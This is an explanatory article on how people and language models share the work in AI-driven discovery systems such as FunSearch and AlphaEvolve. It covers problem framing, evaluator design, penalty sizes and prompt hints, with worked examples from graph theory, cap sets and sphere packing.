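# How the human role is divided in AI-driven scientific discovery systems

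## What people supply and what the machine does

AI-driven scientific discovery systems look for new results in science and mathematics by pairing a language model, which writes possible answers, with a component that scores them. People state the problem, decide or at least influence how the scoring works, and check the output. In between, the model may write thousands or millions of attempts at a single problem, most of which nobody reads.

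Google DeepMind built two of the best-known examples. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. (A cap set is a set of points, in a grid where each coordinate takes three values, with no three on a line.) FunSearch rewrote a single function, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole code files. In trials on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

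The *proposer* is the language model, or group of models, that writes and alters answers. Each answer is a *candidate*, which may be a program, a geometric construction, a molecule, a proof or a hypothesis. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or ranks candidates, which determines which ones are kept. It is usually an ordinary program, but some systems use a language model, called a *judge model*.

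### A generic run

Before AlphaEvolve can start, a person must give it a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive solution) and an evaluation function, which the system cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes using the system to speed up computation on encrypted data, gives much the same list.

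From there the machine works alone. In FunSearch, for example, the system draws two programs from its store, favouring those that scored well, and places them in a prompt with the worse one first, labelled as successive versions of the same function. The proposer writes the next version. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test inputs and combines the results into one number. The system discards programs that overrun their time or memory limit or return invalid output, and adds the rest to the store, where they may be drawn for later prompts.

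Romera-Paredes and colleagues also split the store into "islands", populations that evolve separately, to keep the whole search from getting stuck on one decent idea. Every so often the system wipes the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of one of the best surviving programs. A typical experiment used 15 processes sampling programs from the model and 150 evaluators running in parallel, and the published results took on the order of a million samples. This automated cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping candidates is the *inner loop*.

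In the slower *outer loop*, people read the results, change the problem or the evaluator, and start again. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each. One representative participant started and stopped a series of short runs, modifying the set-up along the way, before the runs that lasted days. The participants also wrote less of the set-up themselves than the list of three inputs suggests. Most typed a light description of the problem, an assistant model drafted the initial program and the evaluation function, and the mathematician corrected the draft after a quick test. The researchers were studying their own company's interface, and participants had a direct channel to the development team, so the favourable comments in the interviews deserve somewhat less weight. The number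 of restarts comes from the system's logs, not the interviews.

People in the outer loop can change the course of the work. In a search for large sets, FunSearch produced a program that slightly raised a lower bound connected with cap sets, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code and noticed that it treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way. They confirmed that the set it built had a matching symmetry and used this observation to considerably improve their constructions.

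### A graph on 50 vertices

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain AlphaEvolve with a small problem from graph theory. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of the pairs. The task is to put as many edges as possible on 50 vertices without creating a triangle or a four-cycle, which is a closed loop through four vertices. Their score is the number of edges, less a penalty for any triangle or four-cycle, and they leave the size of the penalty open. Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search*, attacked the same problem with other search methods and charged one point per forbidden cycle:

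s(G) = e(G) − △(G) − □(G)

Here e(G) is the number of edges in the graph G, △(G) the number of triangles and □(G) the number of four-cycles.

A 50-vertex graph with one vertex joined to all the others has 49 edges and no cycles, so it scores 49. Joining every pair gives 1,225 edges, but also 19,600 triangles and 690,900 four-cycles, for a score of −709,275. The optimum is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, in which each vertex has seven neighbours. It has 175 edges and no triangles or four-cycles, so it scores 175. No graph can score higher, because the known upper bound on edges in an n-vertex graph without these cycles, n√(n − 1)/2, is also 175.

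This score lets a search consider illegal graphs, which helps when the search moves by small changes, since it can pass through an illegal graph on the way to a better legal one. No illegal graph can score higher than the best legal one. Deleting one edge from each triangle and each four-cycle in any graph G removes at most one edge per forbidden cycle, so the legal graph left over has at least s(G) edges. Mehrabian and colleagues state as a lemma that the highest possible score equals the largest number of edges a legal graph can have. The argument depends on the size of the penalty. On three vertices, a triangle scores 3 − 1 = 2, the same as the legal graph with two edges. If the penalty were halved, the triangle would score 2.5, more than any legal graph on three vertices.

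People had therefore made several decisions before the first candidate existed. They chose the question, which Paul Erdős studied in 1975, and the number 50. They decided to score legal graphs only by their number of edges, so one with 160 edges scores lower than one with 161, however elegant it is. They also chose to penalize illegal graphs rather than disqualify them, and set the size of the penalty.

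People also decided what counts as a candidate. It could be a graph, which the search alters one edge at a time, or a program that prints a graph, an approach AlphaEvolve inherited from FunSearch. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, the candidate is a program that searches for graphs within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best one it finds. A given graph earns the same score in all three cases, but the choice of candidate affects which graphs are easy to find. The Hoffman–Singleton graph has a short description in code, but many irregular graphs that no small change can improve may not. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this may be why searching among programs can lead away from such irregular graphs.

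### Direction and scoring

*Scoring* means ranking candidates that the proposer has already produced. *Direction* is broader and covers which questions people or machines pursue, which kinds of answer they explore and which results they take further. In the graph example, the formula s(G) scores the candidates. Deciding to look for graphs without short cycles is part of direction, as is deciding later whether to generalise, publish or drop the run's results.

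The person who writes the evaluator determines what kind of graph the search aims for, as well as how candidates are ranked. Removing the four-cycle term from the formula, for example, changes the best graph from a sparse one to a dense one. By Mantel's 1907 theorem, a triangle-free graph on 50 vertices can have at most 625 edges. The graph that reaches this maximum has two groups of 25 vertices, with every vertex joined to all those in the other group, and it contains 90,000 four-cycles.

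Mehrabian and colleagues, by contrast, got better results without changing the scoring formula. They tried two methods: AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves, and tabu search, an older technique of local improvement. Both did significantly better when the search for a large graph began from a good smaller one. With that change, the researchers improved the best known lower bounds for every size from 64 to 134 vertices.

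A starting graph is part of the *framing*, which is everything people fix before a run except the evaluator: the problem statement, the starting program, the search space and any hints. A system's builders also add their own preferences. For example, FunSearch favours shorter programs when it picks parents, whether or not the user's evaluator measures length.

The central question is whether the person who designs the evaluator controls the direction of the research or only the ranking of what the machine proposes. If scoring fixes the direction, a laboratory could write what it values as a function, test that function thoroughly and leave the rest to the machine. An outsider could then learn where the research was heading by reading the code. If scoring does not fix the direction, the direction also depends on the framing of the problem, on the sorts of answer the proposer model tends to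 write, and on the *final check*, the human decision after the search about which outputs are correct, new and worth pursuing. Two teams with identical evaluators could then produce different science, and an auditor who read only the evaluator would miss part of the steering.

The evaluator for the graph problem is unusually easy to design because the score is proven to match the goal. In most of science, the score is a *proxy*, a computable number that stands in for what the researcher wants but can differ from it. When the goal is an antibiotic, for example, the proxy may be a program's prediction that a molecule will kill bacteria. The person who designs a proxy may therefore steer the search precisely towards something nobody wanted.

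### Four systems compared

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use code for scoring. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which the scientist writes a goal in prose and judge models compare the resulting hypotheses. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with SAGA, a system for designing molecules, materials and chemical processes in which language models write the scoring functions.

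| System | Who picks the problem | Who writes the evaluator | Who proposes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Researchers | Researchers, in code | A language model trained on code, which rewrites one function | Researchers, who read and simplify the best programs |
| AlphaEvolve | The user | The user, sometimes by correcting a model's draft | A group of Gemini models, which rewrites whole files | The user, in a few cases with machine-checked proofs |
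| Co-Scientist | The scientist, in prose | The system, which derives criteria from the goal; the scientist can change them | A team of Gemini agents | Experts, who choose what to test in the laboratory |
| SAGA | Scientists, as a high-level goal | Model agents; in one mode scientists approve or revise the objectives | An optimizer, by default built on a language model | An analyzer agent during the run, scientists and laboratory tests after it |

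Further down the table, models take over from people in writing the evaluator, but people still choose the problem in every system. Even in SAGA's most automatic mode, a person supplies the goal, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that such goals often limit the design space in advance, for instance to small organic molecules.

People also choose among a system's final outputs. Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The oncologists picked five for laboratory tests, favouring compounds that act on several disease pathways. Three of the five reduced the viability of the cancer cells.

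In a more recent experiment, people had much less to do at the start, and most of their work moved to the final check. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a scope, anything from one topic to a whole field, and a standing instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

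Machines that propose and test hypotheses are older than language models. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues built and commissioned at the end of 2005, looked for the yeast genes that encode particular enzymes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. He has a stake in that claim, but *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* also says that Adam ran its experiments, recorded the results and updated its model with no human help beyond maintenance and fresh supplies. It could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

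People designed the space in which Adam worked. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam's builders designed it for growth experiments on yeast and pointed it at "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know an organism has although nobody has identified the gene. Its hypotheses came from a ready-made logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes and pathways, and standard software for finding genes with similar sequences. King now denies that predictive AI models have scientific autonomy, partly because people define their problems. People also defined Adam's problem, although Adam ran the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation by itself.

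## Choosing and framing the problem

Like Adam's builders, people who use FunSearch or AlphaEvolve define the problem, but they do so through code and prompts. They pick a question, restate it as something a program can score, and tell the proposer where to start and what to try.

### The function that FunSearch evolved

For the cap set problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch a short program of four functions and wrote three of them in full. `evaluate` checks that a set of vectors is a cap set and returns its size. `solve` builds the set by sorting all the vectors by priority and going down the list, adding each one that does not complete a line with those already chosen. `main` runs `solve` and passes the result to `evaluate`. The language model rewrote only `priority`, which takes a vector and returns a number, starting from a version that returned zero for every vector.

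The part that people wrote, which the researchers call the skeleton, lets even a very simple priority function find a respectable answer in a huge search space. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. If the priority function ranks every vector without a 2 above all the others, `solve` collects the 2⁸ = 256 vectors made only of zeros and ones. No three of them lie on a line, because three different points on a line must take the values 0, 1 and 2 in at least one coordinate. No other vector can be added, since every vector containing a 2 lies on a line with two of the 256.

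FunSearch's best priority function produced a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. In three to seven dimensions it only matched the best known sizes, which mathematicians already knew to be the maximum for three to six dimensions.

The skeleton also simplified evaluation. `solve` never adds a vector that completes a line, so every set it returns is legal and `evaluate` only has to count the vectors. In the graph problem, the score had to include a penalty to discourage illegal graphs. The skeleton can in principle produce any cap set, since a priority function that puts the members of a given set first will rebuild that set, but it makes some sets much easier to describe than others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that a fixed skeleton may limit which programs the system can discover. They kept it because results improved when the model did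 not have to rewrite familiar code and risk new mistakes.

After noticing the symmetry in FunSearch's program, the researchers narrowed the search further to sets with that symmetry, still scoring each set by its size. This ruled out most possible sets, but the much smaller space let the search reach higher dimensions. The lower bound on the cap set capacity, a number that describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension, rose to 2.2202. This gain was more than four times as large as the one from the unrestricted search.

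The researchers framed a practical problem, online bin packing, in the same way. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. People wrote the loop that places the items, and the model rewrote only the function that scores the available bins. It started from "best fit", the common rule of choosing the fullest bin that still has room. On test cases with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. This set-up could only produce rules for scoring bins, so it could not produce a program that went back and repacked earlier items.

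### From skeletons to prompts

AlphaEvolve places fewer limits on the proposer than FunSearch did. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce from AlphaEvolve's original white paper, FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines in any language. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from stronger models. AlphaEvolve can also spend hours evaluating one candidate and can optimize several scores at once. Its prompts can include background, advice and detailed feedback, while FunSearch's contained only earlier solutions.

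When the code sets fewer limits, people can do more of the framing in the prompt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* scored candidates by their speed on Google's chips, provided that they passed tests of correctness and security. Either a new algorithm or a better-organised version of the existing one could have scored well. The researchers wrote prompts that steered AlphaEvolve towards the scheduling and layout of data, and away from new algorithms. They also chose which parts of the code it could edit, so that there was enough to improve without putting the security guarantees at risk.

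The reported improvements are of the kind the researchers asked for. AlphaEvolve unrolled a loop, split a large array in two and removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which together cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Other kinds of changes could also have increased speed, but a comparison with neutral prompts would be needed to show how much of the result came from the steering.

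### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues drew their 67 problems, some solved and some open, from the literature on analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They could restate most of these problems as a search for upper or lower bounds on some quantity. Often only one of the two bounds suited AlphaEvolve, because it searches for examples, and an example usually proves a bound in only one direction.

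A simple case is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, according to the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, a Catalan research institute, in its interview with Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians on the project. The arrangement proves a lower bound, that the kissing number is at least 593. No arrangement can prove that 594 is impossible, because that is a claim about every arrangement. A mathematician who gives this problem to AlphaEvolve has therefore chosen to work only on raising the lower bound.

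Other problems needed more alteration. In one, an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the possible answers include every non-negative function on an interval, which is too many for a computer to search directly. People therefore restricted the search to functions that a finite list of numbers can describe, such as step functions, a choice that also limits how good the answer can be. An explicit formula had given a bound of about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. Numerical searches over step functions lowered it to 1.5099, and AlphaEvolve then lowered it to 1.5053.

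Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but their team included two Google DeepMind mathematicians and had months of practice. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a slower process, in which subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if each set-up takes hours once a team has spent months learning how to make good ones.

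Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Georgiev and colleagues reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, so the list does not leave out failures. But they mostly picked problems they could turn into optimization, so the results don't measure how well the system would do on mathematics in general.

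### Search mode and generalizer mode

The users also chose what kind of answer they wanted. If they needed only a good construction of one particular size, they used search mode, where the candidates are search programs. Calling a language model takes far more computation than checking a graph, but one call can produce a program that checks millions of graphs without further calls.

In this mode, each new program starts from the best construction found so far and is scored on the improvement it makes. Programs that search widely may do best early in a run, while small adjustments matter more near the end. The final construction can come from several specialised programs run in succession. People can study the construction, but they can seldom learn from the programs why it is good.

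In generalizer mode, each candidate program must produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues got better general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small n. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas.

The choice of mode changes the framing and the evaluator even when the mathematical question is the same. The candidate is a different kind of program, and the evaluator tests it on different inputs. Generalizer mode tends to return something closer to a formula, which a mathematician can take further. In one case, AlphaEvolve built sets in three dimensions from complicated high-degree surfaces. The four researchers simplified this by hand, using lower-degree surfaces and a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better construction. One of them, Terence Tao,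 developed it into a separate paper. A construction found in search mode also led to a paper by Tao.

When an AI system produces a readable program, people can find something in it that they weren't looking for. Quanta Magazine describes a group of mathematicians who wanted pairs of permutations (ways of ordering n items) with a large "d-invariant", which roughly measures how complex the network of orderings between the two is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, realised that the program shrank to about five lines when n was a power of two. The group then worked out that the networks in those cases contained enormous hypercubes, which they had not asked for or expected, and made that discovery their result.

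### A hint about Nikodym sets

The clearest test of framing in Georgiev and colleagues' work concerns Nikodym sets in a finite plane. The plane has q² points, where q is the number of values each coordinate can take. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point x in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build Nikodym sets of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q), where the last term grows no faster than a constant times q log q. They also knew that such sets can't be much smaller.

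Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve the problem without hints, and it found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). They then reran the experiment and told it that a size of q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, but not how to build such a set. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions of size q² − cq^(3/2), for a small positive constant c, and eventually found several different ones of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q).

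If q is 101², or 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points, and q log q is about 94,000, compared with about 1.03 million for q^(3/2). These figures show only the scale of the saving, because the O notation does not specify the constants.

The evaluator measured the size of the sets in both runs, so a good score was also possible in the first run, but the search did not reach it. The difference came from how the prompt framed the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call the effect curious and do not explain it. The hint may have helped the model recall a construction from its training data. The formula could also have been a clue to the method, since q^(3/2) is a whole number when q is a perfect square, which suggests constructions that use the square root of q.

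The search depends partly on chance, and the account does not give the number of times the researchers ran each of the two set-ups, which limits what can be concluded from the test. The hint was also known to be true, whereas on an open problem a researcher could only guess what size is achievable.

In another experiment, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a relevant paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code, again measuring progress only by size. After a few hundred rounds, it had reproduced the construction and improved it slightly with tricks that happened to work for small primes.

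Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the subject. They report that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, and that AlphaEvolve got as much as it could out of the advice while keeping to its gist. If that is right, an expert's hint both speeds up the search and determines which family of answers it explores.

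This evidence comes from the researchers' experience. They did not compare experts' and non-experts' scores on the same problems, and experts may also write better evaluators or stop unpromising runs sooner. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the team's results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two, without being expert in many of the fields. He also said that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, for reasons the team does not understand.

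### Simple baselines

If framing matters this much, elaborate search methods may matter less than they appear to. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. It compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which is not publicly available. Random sampling asks the model for a program many times from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, picks a few at random from those that ran without errors, and shows them to the model with their scores before it writes the next batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

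Each method had $20 per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received the same prompt, with very little expert knowledge in it. Random sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and sequential sampling on six. Five of the problems show how much the pattern varies:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
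| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the search space mostly determines how much a result can improve. Their main example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform. The score multiplies the distance from zero beyond which the function is never negative by the corresponding distance for its transform. Earlier researchers had built their functions from the first four terms of a series. Within that family, every method in the table lowered the old bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni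 and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

They changed the evaluator to accept a wider class of functions while still measuring the same quantity. Search space and scoring may be separate decisions, but here one person could make both in the same file. Whoever writes an evaluator of this kind also determines which answers the search can consider.

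Gideoni and colleagues also tested three other problems by shrinking the search space. When they limited the radius of the circles to 0.1, for example, all the methods reached 2.514, well below the usual 2.64 or so. These tests are weaker evidence, because ruling out the best known answers is bound to make the results worse. Only the uncertainty inequality shows the effect of enlarging the space.

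ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result and suggests, among other things, mixing circle sizes and putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three test runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. With only six runs, chance would produce a split this favourable to the standard prompt one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

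The same expert prompt lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after seeing ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so its warnings did not fit the mistakes of other methods.

In the $20 comparison, the best result on the kissing number problem was 438, far below the 592 that mathematicians already had. AlphaEvolve's 593 probably came from a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It also includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. There is little reason to think the researchers treated ShinkaEvolve unfairly, because two of the three had ties to Sakana AI, the company behind it, and they adjusted its settings to help it.

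Other experiments suggest that the search loop matters more. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares methods for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Every method had 64 proposals per run, the same small model and the same evaluator. Prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while all three versions of evolutionary search kept improving. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that their system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions. After removing components one at a time, they concluded that the combination mattered more than any single part. They were comparing elaborate systems with each other, so their result does not contradict the good results from simple sampling.

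Perhaps the loop matters more where the model's first attempts are poor. For a well-known packing problem, a model can write a competent optimization program straight away, and the choice of search space then limits how good the result can be. The model may have no ready-made method for a mobile network. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) falls between the two camps. It proposes a simple procedure that changes only the program, not the model, and claims better results than repeated sampling, evolution and extra training.

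The proposer also narrows the search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had language models alter a program 300 times in succession, in 150 such chains with 50 different prompts. The median chain produced only about ten distinct program structures, and most changes swapped small details within a familiar template. Random mutation, an older technique, kept finding new structures from the same starting programs. Rewording the prompt did little to widen the range of programs. The Nikodym hint may have worked because it gave the model a specific target, which a general request for variety does not.

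### Problems without a cheap score

All of these comparisons use problems that already have an efficient evaluator. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues listed what made a problem suitable for FunSearch: an efficient evaluator, a score that registers small improvements, and a program skeleton with one part left to evolve. They considered proof search unsuitable because they did not see how to give a proof attempt a sufficiently informative score. AlphaEvolve does not need a skeleton, but Georgiev and colleagues found that it worked best when the score was smooth enough to improve in small steps, and sometimes struggled when it was not.

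This favours some parts of mathematics over others. Gómez-Serrano told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that quantitative and concrete fields were likely to adopt such tools first, since a computer handles numbers more easily than abstract concepts. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao singles out optimization problems, where he says mathematicians can now quickly look for counterexamples to a possible inequality or check their beliefs about which cases are extreme. Both men helped to develop or test AlphaEvolve, and they are describing where it is useful rather than measuring what mathematicians now work on. Still, if one kind of problem takes a day or two to try and another takes months, researchers have an obvious reason to try more of the first.

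Georgiev and colleagues imagine running AlphaEvolve on large classes of conjectures and labelling those it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard", to help researchers decide where to direct their efforts. The label would measure difficulty for only one kind of search. AlphaEvolve could fail because a conjecture is deep or because nobody has found a good score for it, and the two cases would call for quite different work. Problems that nobody can score would not get a label.

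The boundary has moved since 2023. Gideoni and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which both AlphaEvolve and a much simpler system searched for computer-checkable formal proofs of open problems. People can also use a language model without an automatic evaluator. Quanta Magazine reports that Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimization method from 1983. The model kept producing incorrect proofs, and Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He needed about 12 hours over three days for a simplified version and a few more days for the full proof. Evaluating the proofs himself let him work on a problem that had no score, but he could go only as fast as he could read.

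## Writing and repairing an evaluator in code

Ryu could read each proof his model produced, but AlphaEvolve may write tens of thousands of programs in a single run, too many for anyone to read, so another program has to evaluate them. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the documentation for the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, rules out any problem that requires a person to assess each solution.

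### Inside the evaluator

In Google DeepMind's white paper, the evaluator is a Python function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate and returns one or more named numbers. AlphaEvolve searches for candidates that maximize these numbers, so a user who wants to minimize a quantity such as running time puts a minus sign in front of it. For mathematical problems the function is often as simple as the one FunSearch used for cap sets.

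Engineering problems usually need more checks, which Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* arranges in three stages. The evaluator first looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the candidate's main code. A candidate that fails receives a penalty such as −10¹² and skips the remaining stages. The evaluator then runs each remaining candidate in an isolated environment and counts how many correctness tests it passes. For candidates that are safe and correct, the last stage measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. Besides the overall score, the evaluator returns sub-scores, penalties and error logs. The logs go into later prompts so the proposer can respond to its mistakes.

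Some tests are too slow to run on every candidate. The white paper allows for about 100 hours of computation per candidate, spread over many machines, while Google Cloud advises users to keep each evaluation to roughly ten minutes. Both recommend a cascade, in which every candidate takes a quick test and only the promising ones go on to a slower one. This saves time but discards any candidate that fails the quick test and would have done well on the slower one.

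Whoever writes the evaluator must also decide how to score invalid answers. Georgiev and colleagues decided this separately for each problem. When they asked for squares that fit inside a larger square without overlapping, any invalid arrangement scored minus infinity. For the kissing number, they measured how much the spheres overlapped. Two spheres of radius 1 overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so each pair at a distance d below 2 added 2 − d to a total that AlphaEvolve had to reduce to zero.

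Google Cloud's guidance is divided on whether correctness should be a strict condition. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends that it should, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against candidates that game the score. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends turning even strict conditions into gradual penalties. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because otherwise the search cannot distinguish it from one that passes none. Strict conditions can leave the search with nothing to improve on, but with a gradual penalty, a candidate may gain more by breaking a condition than it loses.

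Google DeepMind found that returning several scores at once often improved results, even when the user cared about only one of them. It suggests this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in prompts leads to more varied candidates. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores at most. With more, almost every program is unbeaten on some combination of scores, and the search loses direction.

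Users who combine several measures into one number have to weigh them against each other. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that a measure with no upper limit will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. For example, if a user subtracts running time in milliseconds from accuracy, saving two milliseconds raises the score more than going from no correct answers to all correct answers.

If nobody can write a scoring formula but an expert can say which of two results is better, Google Cloud suggests collecting many such choices and fitting a statistical model to them, then using the model to score results. The expert's judgement still determines the ranking, but the expert gives it in advance, on examples.

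The proposer cannot edit any of this. In the white paper's set-up, the user puts special comments around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and `evaluate` stays outside them. The commercial version separates the evaluator from the proposer further. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer. These arrangements protect the evaluator's code from changes, but they do not ensure that a high score means what the user thinks it means.

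### Correct scores that give little guidance

A score can be correct, in that the right answer gets the best possible value, and still give little help in finding that answer. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of arranging seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Other mathematicians had already proved that such an arrangement exists.

An obvious score, the number of pairs of cylinders that touch, would not reflect how close the other pairs are to touching. Seven cylinders form 21 pairs, so an arrangement that scored 21 would solve the problem. Any arrangement in which two cylinders overlap would score minus infinity. Two cylinders touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart, which almost never happens by chance, so nearly every arrangement would score zero or minus infinity. Moving two axes from 2.5 to 2.1 apart would not change the score.

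Georgiev and colleagues instead asked AlphaEvolve to minimize a sum over the pairs:

L = Σ (2 − d)²

Here d is the distance between the axes of two cylinders. A pair at a distance of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum and a pair at 2.1 adds only 0.01, so the score improves as a pair gets closer to touching. The sum is zero only if all 21 pairs touch. The two scores therefore have the same solutions, but they rank other arrangements very differently.

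AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which is close enough to zero for known techniques to turn the result into a proof. The mathematicians who first settled the question needed about four months of processor time for one solution, although their work included the proof. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the sum below 0.003, which Georgiev and colleagues take as a hint that eight is impossible. They say the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but they give no results for the counting version, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

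The continuous score needed its own safeguard against rounding errors, which can make almost parallel cylinders seem to touch at a very distant point. The evaluator therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty with a problem about hyperplanes, the equivalent of flat planes in higher dimensions. The task was to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that the search easily found an answer with n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with the mathematician's hint, but then had no measure of whether a new idea was a step in the right direction. The mathematician asked whether a score of 5.1 could mean six hyperplanes that were close to becoming five. They discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges with five, which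 the mathematician considered natural, while warning that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search move through incomplete answers while still favouring complete ones.

The size of the penalty matters here, as it did in the graph problem. Suppose an answer's score is the number of hyperplanes plus p times the fraction of edges they miss, and lower is better. Six hyperplanes that cut every edge score 6. Five that miss 1% of the edges score 5.5 if p is 50, which beats the complete answer, but 7 if p is 200, which doesn't. If p is larger than the number of edges, missing even one edge adds more to the score than using an extra hyperplane. *Scoring approaches* recommends the same kind of rule for a program that plays matches, where higher is better. The score is the number of wins plus a bonus of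 less than 1 for points scored, so that points can break ties but never outweigh a win.

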